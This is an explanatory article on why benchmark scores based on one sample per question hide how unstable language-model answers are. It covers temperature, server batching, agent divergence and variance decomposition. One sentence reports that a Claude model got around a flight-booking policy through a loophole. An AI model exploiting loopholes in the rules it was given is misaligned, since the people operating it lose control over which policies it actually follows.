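# Why single-sample scores hide the instability of model answers

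## What one answer per question can and cannot show

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. Developers and outside testers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the replies. The result is usually a single score, the percentage of questions the model got right. But models generally choose their words partly by chance, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Many published scores are still based on one reply per question. This practice extends to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe one attempt per task as standard in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

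### How a model generates an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Because each pick affects all later ones, one unusual token early on can change the reasoning that follows. A *sample* is one complete answer generated this way, or one complete attempt by an agent.

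The *temperature* setting controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens. The model gives each token a raw number z, and the software picks that token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token is "true" with probability 0.6 and "false" with probability 0.4. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "true" rises to 0.69, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.55. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, here "true".

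Setting the temperature to 0 stops a model's answers from varying, but it also changes the behaviour being scored. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at temperature 0. In one of Miller's examples, a model takes a true/false test at temperature 1. Its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly over the questions between one third and one, so its average score is 67%. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly where that chance was above one half and never where it was below, and the average rises to 75%.

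Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully remove the variation either, and it is often impossible. Outputs can still vary, for instance because a provider's servers process requests in batches, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Reasoning models, which write out a long working before they answer, do not let users set the temperature, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found when they tried to hold it at 0 for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). An error message that a user posted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* shows that the model accepts only the default value of 1.

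### From marks to a score

Benchmarks mark samples differently depending on the task. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the chosen option with the answer key. For coding tasks, it runs tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. For open-ended replies, a person or a second language model applies a written rubric. In the simplest case, each method gives a mark of 1 or 0.

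A score is only as good as the rule used to assign it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that allowed a better solution for the customer.

The *success probability* of a model on a question is the chance that a fresh sample gets a mark of 1. It might be 0.9 on one question and 0.5 on another. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that this probability measures difficulty for one particular agent under one particular grader, and that the same task may be easier or harder for another agent. Testers usually cannot observe the probability directly, so they generate many samples and use the fraction that are correct as an estimate. For example, 14 correct out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.7. Zhang, Cai and Chen, in *Beyond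 the Singular*, use this kind of fraction as a difficulty score for each prompt.

A *run* is one pass through the whole benchmark, with one sample per question. The single-sample score is the share of correct answers in a run. Testers use it to estimate the *mean score*, the average of the success probabilities over all questions. The literature often writes the mean score as pass@1, the simplest case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. The mean score can be far from the success probability on every question. For example, Milletarì and Kundu imagine an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of its tasks and 0.8 on the rest, which gives a mean score of 0.35.

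A single run gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the mean score. If a model has a 0.7 probability of answering a question correctly, its mark on that question would average 0.7 over many repetitions. The same reasoning applies to every question, so the expected value of a run's average mark is the mean score. A given run may score too high or too low, but not systematically in either direction. The score is therefore a valid estimate of the average, though critics of single-run scores sometimes write as if it were not.

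The *standard error* measures how noisy a score is. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. When each answer is marked 1 or 0, Miller gives the usual formula, √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A score of 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. The formula treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions, so the interval is for the model's average score over that pool.

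### Two models with a mean score of 60%

Two imaginary models take a benchmark of 100 questions. Model A always solves the same 60 questions and never solves the other 40. Model B solves each question with probability 0.6. Both have a mean score of 60%.

Over repeated runs, model A scores 60 every time, while model B's score varies. B answers each of the 100 questions correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Its score therefore has a standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 points, and roughly one run in four falls outside 55 to 65. On any one question, two runs of B are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they match in correctness on 52% of questions, on average.

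| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 60% | 60% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0 | about 4.9 points |
| Questions right in both of two runs | 60 | 36 on average |
| Questions wrong in both of two runs | 40 | 16 on average |
| Same verdict in two runs | 100% | 52% on average |
| Usual standard error from one run | about 4.9 points | about 4.9 points |

With only one run, the tester has 100 marks, about 60 of them ones. A score of 57 or 63 would not identify the model as B, because the tester doesn't know that A would have scored 60. The pattern of marks doesn't help either. Suppose the questions are drawn at random from a large pool, of which A always solves 60% and never solves the rest, while B has a 0.6 chance of solving each one. Each mark is then a 1 with probability 0.6 for either model, independently of the others. Every possible list of marks is therefore as probable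 under A as under B, so no statistical method can distinguish the models using a single run. A second run on the same questions would distinguish them, because A would repeat all 100 marks and B essentially never would.

There are two ways around this, but each works only in limited cases. A tester who knows something about the questions may notice that all the failures concern, say, organic chemistry, and suspect a model like A. When the answer is a single token with no written reasoning before it, Miller recommends reading the model's probability for the correct token, which gives the success probability in one pass.

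The two models also have the same standard error, 4.9 points, but for different reasons. A's answers never change, so its uncertainty comes entirely from which questions were on the test, while B's comes entirely from resampling its answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes a model similar to A, which answers deterministically and can solve half of a large pool of questions. Its score on 100 questions drawn from that pool has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the tester cares only about these 100 questions, A's 60% is exact and the usual interval around it is far too wide.

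The same gap in knowledge exists for each individual question. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, point out that one sample cannot separate a success probability of 0.6 from one of 0.99, since both will probably produce a correct answer. If every success probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible beforehand, the 95% range for that probability still runs from 0.16 to 0.99 after one correct answer. Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. When Kher and colleagues tested a model on 15 simulated household tasks, a single run failed four of them, but the model solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated attempts.

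Real models fall between A and B. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, five times per wording at temperature 0.7. Two answers to the same wording differed in correctness in 6.6% of cases, so the verdicts matched in 93.4%, much nearer to A's 100% than to B's 52%. Other cases are closer to B. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results from three runs per benchmark. Most scores moved by less than a point, but the score on a 100-question benchmark had an average standard deviation of 3.1.

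Real test results can also have equal averages but unequal stability. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. The table set was therefore more like A above than the logic set was.

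### Who the single score misleads

If a user asks either model a random benchmark question once, the single-sample score correctly predicts a 60% chance of a right answer. But the user cannot infer from the score alone how either model will behave on a particular question. With A, the chance on that question is either 1 or 0, and asking again changes nothing. With B, a second try may well turn a wrong answer into a right one, and a user who relies on the model after one success will still get a wrong answer 40% of the time. Users can at least plan around predictable failures, but, as Rabanser and colleagues point out about agents, accuracy alone cannot distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate.

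Kher and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 nano passed 17 of 27 questions from GAIA, a test of assistants that search the web, in a single run. After repeated sampling, the most probable number of questions the model would get right more than 90% of the time was six. The single run used temperature 0 and the repeated samples used temperature 1, which may account for some of the drop in the average score from 63% to about 54%. Even so, the 17 passes greatly overstated how many questions the model could answer reliably.

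A developer who runs each of two versions of a system once cannot tell whether the system resembles A or B. If it resembles B, the difference between two runs of the *unchanged* version has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, and the two scores will differ by five points or more about half the time. A rise from 58 to 64 after a change to the prompt is then weak evidence that the change helped. If the system resembles A, the same rise means that it now solves six more of these questions than before. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst run of the same agent, so an apparent improvement from 31% to 33% could be due to chance. Comparing only the best runs is even less reliable. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both had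 a best run of 0.80, but Qwen could not reproduce that score in its other runs.

A single run is least useful to a safety assessor looking for rare failures. Suppose a test has 100 harmful prompts that the model should refuse. One model always complies with the same prompt and always refuses the other 99. Another complies with each prompt 1% of the time. Both have a mean refusal rate of 99%, but the first has one specific failure to find and fix, while the second can fail on any prompt. A single run of the second model has a 37% chance of showing no failures. If a run shows one failure, the assessor cannot tell from that run alone which of the two models produced it.

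The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that risk assessments use worst-case statistics, such as the refusal rate on the worst prompt, instead of the average. One sample per prompt cannot measure that rate. Kher and colleagues point out that a single failure on any prompt sets the estimate for the worst prompt to zero, whether the model refuses that prompt almost always or almost never. When they sampled GPT-4o mini repeatedly on 100 harmful prompts, they found a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the prompts less than 2% of the time.

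## Why repeated runs differ, and by how much

Two runs of the same model on the same benchmark can differ for four reasons. The software picks tokens partly by chance. Even without chance, the arithmetic behind the token probabilities can vary slightly between requests. An agent's tools and environment may respond differently the second time. And the grader may score the same work differently. Rewording a prompt also changes answers, but that is a different kind of variation, which the experiments below excluded by keeping the prompt fixed.

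### Random token choice

Above temperature 0, two samples usually diverge within a few words. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same coding task and recorded the first token where they differed. For DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, the median at temperature 1 was the fifth token.

How far this moves a score depends on the benchmark. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 Turbo and several smaller open models, all now old, many times at temperature 1. GPT-4 Turbo's score had a standard deviation of 0.43 points on MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions, and 2.65 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Most of this gap comes from the number of questions. Chance gains and losses cancel out better over 3,000 questions than over 164, and this alone would make the HumanEval figure about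 4.3 times as large. The actual ratio is 6.2. Song and colleagues attribute the steadiness of multiple-choice tests to their format, since choosing among a few options leaves less room for variation than writing a program, but format can account for only the rest of the gap. Larger models did not vary less than smaller ones.

### Why temperature 0 does not make answers repeatable

Even at temperature 0, repeated runs can produce different text because the model's probabilities vary slightly between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to the way computers add numbers and, ultimately, to the number of people using the server.

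Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and drop whatever does not fit. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. What the computer drops depends on the order of addition. The sum (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer drops the 0.1 when adding it to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

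A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and adding them in a different order can change the result. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum among many cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that this changes the order of addition between identical requests, because the operations used in text generation do not add numbers in order of arrival. When its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result each time.

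The order of addition changes because the batch size changes. A server processes many users' requests together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can take one row of numbers and add it up from start to finish. When the batch is small, that would leave cores idle, so the software cuts each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds the partial sums at the end. The total then differs in its last digits. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities on a quiet server and on a busy one, even though each calculation is exactly repeatable for a given batch.

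Such tiny differences matter only where two tokens are almost equally likely. There they can change which token ranks first, and the text then continues differently.

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

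The engineers then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. The new kernels were *batch-invariant*, which means they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Only three operations add up many numbers and so needed the change: normalisation (which rescales the numbers inside the model), matrix multiplication, and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

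Changing only the kernels removed all the variation, which is strong evidence that they caused it. But the test used a single prompt, and it counted different wordings, not errors. A biography that says "New York City" is no less correct. The changed kernels are also slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only the people who run a server can change its kernels, so anyone testing a model over the internet has to use what the provider offers.

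In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, all old by now, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0. On some tasks, the same model's best and worst scores differed by as much as 15 points.

Wording changed between runs far more often than answers did. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o gave the same text in all ten runs for 37% of the questions but chose the same option in all ten for 99.6%. On 100 college mathematics questions, it never gave the same text in all ten runs, and it chose the same option every time on only half. Agreement was lower where outputs were longer, perhaps because each extra token is another chance to diverge.

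Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause because outside companies hosted the models. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output never changed, which fits the later explanation.

### How one token becomes a different solution

An early one-token difference can affect an agent's work more than it affects a plain answer, because the agent's text includes commands whose results feed back into the text.

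Bjarnason and colleagues trace how two attempts by Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, diverged at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to the code that divides long lists into pages in Django, a framework for building websites. The attempts matched for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first, the model looked in one file, whose location it had assumed, and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

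This is only one pair of transcripts, and the attempts kept diverging after token 94, so we can't conclude that one phrase decided the outcome. But the pair does show that a difference as small as one phrase can start the divergence.

Setting the temperature to 0 mostly delays the point where two runs diverge. The median first difference moved from token 5 to token 56 for DeepSWE-preview, and from token 9 to token 32 for Qwen3-32B. Both are still very early in a long coding session, which may explain why agents' scores vary about as much at temperature 0 as above it. Once two attempts have diverged near the start, the cause of the divergence probably matters less to the result than how easily an attempt at the task can either succeed or fail.

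### Tools, surroundings and graders

Bjarnason and colleagues say that tool execution and timing may also cause variation, but their figures don't separate these effects from those of token choice and arithmetic.

Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, describe causes of variation in a benchmark that they run every night on their own coding assistant. One was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen to overlap in time. It crashed the software around the agent during an attempt that called several tools at once. The messages that the agent receives can also change from one attempt to the next, because a language model plays the part of the developer.

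The company hosting the model can also affect its score. On the AgentLens quality index, which runs from 0 to 100, GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 over five runs on the testers' own hardware. It scored 60.6 when they reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other hosts. Kimi K2.6 came last with 28.1, which Podivilov and colleagues blame mainly on a fault in how OpenRouter handled the model's tool calls. A fault like that lowers every run until somebody fixes it, so repeating the run before then would not reveal it.

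Testers also have to decide which failures count against the model. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, a test of whether models can operate particle-physics software, Singh and Vempati (2026) repeated every call that failed because of a timeout or a provider's error, but scored answers cut off at the length limit as they stood. Gemma 4 26B reached the limit in 20 of 140 answers and had the most variable score of the ten models they ran repeatedly.

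Their grader is a fixed program that always gives the same answer the same mark, so it adds no variation. Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge instead. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same recorded attempts by agents built on those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons, and in 18% each judge preferred the agent from its own model family. These figures measure disagreement between two judges. Measuring how often one judge contradicts itself would require giving it the same answer several times.

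Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, concede that some of the spread they measured may have come from using the model o3-mini to judge answers on one of their six tasks. They also found that noisy evaluation inside a system can make its results less stable. Some systems search through partial solutions and score each one to decide which to pursue. When the researchers replaced this rough scoring with exact scoring on Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, average results rose and the spread between runs shrank.

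### How far scores move between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs. These gaps reflect all these sources together. Their 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified cover 12 configurations, which combine three models, two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands) and two temperature settings.

The gap between the best and worst run tends to grow with the number of runs. With ten runs, it is usually about three standard deviations. The standard deviation is therefore easier to apply to other tests. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

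| Model and scaffold | Mean score at the recommended temperature (standard deviation) | Mean score at temperature 0 (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
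| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

At temperature 0 the standard deviation was the same or higher in all six rows. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that temperature 0 made the scores steadier. The pattern held both for Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, which Bjarnason and colleagues ran on their own GPUs, and for Devstral-2, which they used through its maker's servers.

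ReasonBENCH has more repeats, with 30 runs of every configuration on each task. Potatmitis and colleagues tested ten reasoning strategies, such as sampling several solutions or searching through partial ones, on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and tested 12 models with one plain prompting method. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the leading strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs. A tester who ran each of the two once would fail to see the better one ahead nearly a quarter of the time. If run scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the two averages is about one standard deviation of a single run. The leading model beat its nearest competitor in 88% of head-to-head runs.

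Potamitis and colleagues also reran some of the strategies at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The middle half of the scores spread about as widely at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely. This shows that other causes can produce a spread of this size without token sampling, but not how much sampling contributes when it is present, so their conclusion that sampling cannot be the dominant cause of the variation goes somewhat too far. They list batching on the provider's servers and random steps within the strategies among the possible other causes, but they tested neither.

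Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised average scores but left the spread between runs unchanged. Letting three models reason for longer increased the cost but did not reliably make the results better or steadier.

In ReasonBENCH, Potatmitis and colleagues divided the variance of all the individual marks into parts, such as differences between benchmarks, between systems and between questions. They attributed 1.2% of the variance for strategies and 0.6% for models to repeating the run. This "repeat effect" captures only a shift common to a whole run, as when a system does slightly better on everything in run 7 than in run 8, so a small value doesn't show that individual answers are stable. If a system gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong in run 7, and does the reverse in run 8, both marks change, but the totals are equal and the repeat effect is zero.

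The repeat effect can be small even when a model's answers are close to coin tosses. Model B, the imaginary model that solves every question with probability 0.6, is an example. Each of its marks has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 0.049 between runs, which is a variance of 0.0024. The repeat effect is therefore about 1% (0.0024 / 0.24).

Question-level changes are part of the variance that the ReasonBENCH analysis leaves unexplained, which is 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. The analysis already accounts for some questions being easier than others for a given system, so much of the unexplained variance should come from the same system doing better or worse on the same question in different runs. It may also include other things, such as an inconsistent judge, but Potatmitis and colleagues did not break it down further.

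### Steady totals, unsteady items

Changes on individual questions can cancel out, leaving the total almost unchanged. Singh and Vempati ran ten models five times each on the 28 main tasks of HEPToolBench. The standard deviation of a model's mean score between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.0126 across the ten models. Yet 49 of the 280 model-task pairs, or 17.5%, passed in some runs and failed in others.

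The totals stayed steady for two reasons. First, the score gives partial credit, so a wrong value in one critical field can turn a pass into a fail while losing only some of the marks. Second, gains on some tasks offset losses on others. A typical model had about five tasks whose verdict changed between runs. If each of those verdicts were an independent coin toss, the number of passes would have a standard deviation of 1.1 tasks. Singh and Vempati measured 0.94, so the verdicts seem to change independently rather than improve or worsen together from run to run.

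The count of 49 is also a minimum, because five repeats miss some of the instability. A model that solves a task with probability 0.95 will produce five identical verdicts 77% of the time.

Answers can differ between runs even when they all get the same verdict. Singh and Vempati asked a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, for the same physics input file 100 times. All 100 answers failed, and all contained a mistake in syntax, format or naming. By the stricter of two counts, 58 also got the physics wrong or left some of it out.

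The total in these runs was steady enough for broad comparisons but not for fine ones. For three of the ten models, the mean score Singh and Vempati published from a single run fell outside the range of the five repeats. Llama 3.3 70B passed 13 to 16 tasks on the researchers' own computer and 16 through an online service, so the pass counts are not evidence that the service did better.

AgentLens shows an even sharper contrast. Its 32 cases consist of 16 programming scenarios, each tested with a neutral simulated user and a rude one. Over the five runs of GLM-5.1, the quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points, but the result of the benchmark's objective checks changed between runs in 16 of the 32 cases. The agent passed every time in 15 cases and failed every time in one.

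The index is steady partly because Podivilov and colleagues built it as an average of six components. The objective checks are only one of these, so a six-point change in their pass rate moves the index by one point. Even so, the checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index. Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable cases, but those cases make up half the benchmark. They chose GLM-5.1 because it was a mid-range model likely to expose instability, so results might vary on fewer cases with a much stronger or weaker model.

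Early work on coding agents showed the same pattern. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo six times on 300 software tasks at temperature 0. Its scores stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points. The agent solved 98 different tasks at least once, but the weakest run solved only 52, so at least 46 tasks were solved in some runs but not in others. Yang and colleagues wrote that results on individual tasks "can change considerably".

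This cancelling out helps anyone comparing overall scores, but it can mislead anyone who reads the passes and failures task by task. A developer who sees a task pass one night and fail the next day may look for a bug that does not exist. With GLM-5.1 on AgentLens, half of the cases could change in this way without any change to the agent.

### Why greedy decoding is not a cure

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, does not reliably stop the variation, as the temperature-0 results show. Even a model's refusals of harmful requests can flip at that setting. Greedy decoding also measures a different quantity than sampling does, as Miller's true/false example showed for one-word answers. In a longer answer, the greedy score depends on a single path through the text.

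Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The most likely opening sets up an equation and leads to the right answer, while the other two lead to wrong answers. Greedy decoding always chooses the equation, so it is always right, but samples are right only 40% of the time. If the equation led to the wrong answer and the other two openings led to the right one, greedy decoding would always be wrong and samples would be right 60% of the time.

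Song and colleagues found an example in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A boy pays $60 for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before the cost goes above $10 per class. The answer is 4. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, answered 4 with greedy decoding, but 89% of 128 samples drawn at temperature 1 were wrong. The greedy answer also came from faulty reasoning, because the model reached 4 by subtracting a price of $6 from ten classes.

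Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding usually scored higher on whole benchmarks than sampling did on average. Qwen2-7B scored 83.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and averaged 72.0% with sampling. On HumanEval, the greedy and average sampled scores were 89.6% and 84.1% for GPT-4 Turbo, and 58.5% and 31.8% for Llama-3-8B. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended replies, sampling usually scored slightly higher.

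The choice between greedy decoding and sampling could reverse a ranking. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but trailed by 16.1 to 18.4 when both models sampled their answers. The greedy lead was too small to mean much, but the sampled gap was much larger than chance would produce in averages over 16 runs.

These are old models, and greedy decoding has not kept its advantage with all newer ones. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, temperature 0 made no clear difference to Devstral-2, but DeepSWE-preview scored more than a third lower at temperature 0 than at its recommended temperature of 1. Because the difference can go in either direction, a tester cannot convert a greedy score into a sampled one with a fixed correction. It is sensible to test at the setting people will use.

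## How much of a score's uncertainty comes from resampling the model

*Sampling noise* is the variation in a benchmark score that arises because the model answers the same questions differently each time. *Question noise* is the variation that arises because a different, equally suitable set of questions might have been easier or harder for the model. Repeating the benchmark averages out sampling noise but does not reduce question noise, so how much a tester gains from extra samples depends on the relative size of the two.

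### Splitting the variance

Suppose a tester draws N questions at random from a large pool, takes K samples on each, and averages all the marks. Two properties of the model on that pool determine how much the score varies:

- Q, the between-question variance, is the variance of the success probability p from one question to another. It is zero if the model finds every question equally hard.
- S, the within-question variance, is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single mark. It is zero if the model always passes or always fails each question, and largest if every p is 0.5.

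The *law of total variance*, a standard result in probability, makes it possible to work out the two contributions separately and add them. Hold the questions fixed to begin with. The K marks on one question are independent, so their average has variance p(1 − p)/K. Averaging over N questions divides the variance by N, so resampling contributes S/(NK). Now let the questions vary and imagine unlimited samples on each, so that the score equals the average success probability of the N questions. That average has variance Q/N. The total is

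variance of the score = (Q + S/K) / N

and the standard error is its square root. Taking more samples reduces only the S term, while adding questions reduces both.

With one sample per question, the variance is (Q + S)/N. For any model with mean score m, Q + S equals m(1 − m), so this variance is the square of the usual standard error. Estimating Q and S separately takes at least two samples per question.

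To estimate S, the tester takes the fraction f of correct samples on each question, computes f(1 − f) × K/(K − 1), and averages over the questions. To estimate Q, the tester takes the variance of f across questions and subtracts S/K, the part due to sampling noise in f. Wang shows that this works far better than comparing the totals of a few runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five samples each, the estimate from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

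Miller gives an example in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Q is then 1/12 and S is 1/6, so sampling noise makes up two thirds of the variance from a single run. Two samples per question cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, but no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the temperature is no substitute for resampling. If the questions in this example are true/false with one-token answers, temperature 0 makes every success probability either 0 or 1. S falls to zero, but Q triples to 1/4. The variance from one run is therefore the same as before, and repeating the run no longer reduces it.

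### These questions or similar ones

Question noise matters if the tester wants to know how the model would perform on similar questions. The variance is then (Q + S/K)/N, which never falls below Q/N, however many samples the tester takes per question. If the tester only wants to know how the model performs on exactly these questions, the variance is S/(NK), and enough samples can make it as small as the tester likes.

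The imaginary models A and B from earlier, each with a mean score of 60% on 100 questions, are the two extremes. A's success probabilities are all 1 or 0, so Q is 0.24 and S is 0. B's are all 0.6, so Q is 0 and S is 0.24.

| Standard error, in points | A, one sample | A, ten samples | B, one sample | B, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For these 100 questions | 0 | 0 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| For similar questions | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 |

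Taking ten samples per question cuts B's standard error by more than two thirds for either target. It doesn't change A's standard error, because ten identical answers give no information about questions that aren't on the test.

Wang argues that the narrower target is appropriate only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with a published list of questions, or a set of important unsolved problems. Most benchmarks are meant to measure an underlying ability. The paper on Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, bases its confidence intervals on sampling noise alone, which Wang calls incorrect for that reason. Such intervals are valid for those tasks but too narrow for command-line work in general.

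Milletarì and Kundu point out that the formula for the wider target assumes the questions are independent random draws from the pool, but benchmark builders often choose them deliberately. Repeating the runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC), Q/(Q + S), is the share of the variance of individual marks that comes from differences between questions. It is also the correlation between two marks on the same question. The ICC is 1 for model A and 0 for model B.

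Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation (ICC) for agents that search the web, mostly with 64 attempts per question. ICC is the share of the variance in marks that comes from differences between questions. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. GPT-4o had the lowest ICC, on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, where its accuracy was 6.6%. About 70% of the variance in its marks there came from differences between attempts at the same question. GPT-5 reached 44.2% on those questions, with an ICC of 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues counted any attempt that exceeded 120 seconds as wrong, so slow services may account for part of the variation.

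A dependable model can have a low ICC. If a model solves every question with probability 0.99, its ICC is 0 because no question is harder than another. Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that uniform difficulty can lower ICC, but still recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if ICC rises too. That rule is too strict, because a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 on every question still has an ICC of 0, even though repeated samples would clearly show the gain.

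### The pooling error

If a tester takes K samples on each of N questions and uses NK as the sample size in the usual formula, the standard error comes out as √(m(1 − m)/(NK)). This wrongly treats K answers to one question as answers to K different questions. Ten runs of Model A produce the same 100 marks each time, yet this formula cuts the standard error from 4.9 points to 1.5.

The pooled variance is (Q + S)/(NK). For similar questions, the correct variance is the pooled variance multiplied by 1 + (K − 1) × ICC, which statisticians call the *design effect*. For these exact questions, it is the pooled variance multiplied by 1 − ICC. The pooled interval is therefore too narrow for similar questions and too wide for these exact ones, except when ICC is 0, as with model B.

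Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, drawing each task's success probability uniformly from 0 to 1. Both methods gave an average of 48.25%, but the pooled standard error was 2.5 points, while the correct one for generalizing to similar tasks was 7.3. With 100 attempts per task, the pooled standard error shrank further, even though there were still only 20 tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues mistakenly recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals, though they split the variance correctly later in the paper. For GPT-5 on the 26 hardest GAIA questions, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The intraclass correlation they measured implies a standard error of about 7.8 points if the score is meant to generalize to similar questions, and about 0.7 if it describes only these 26.

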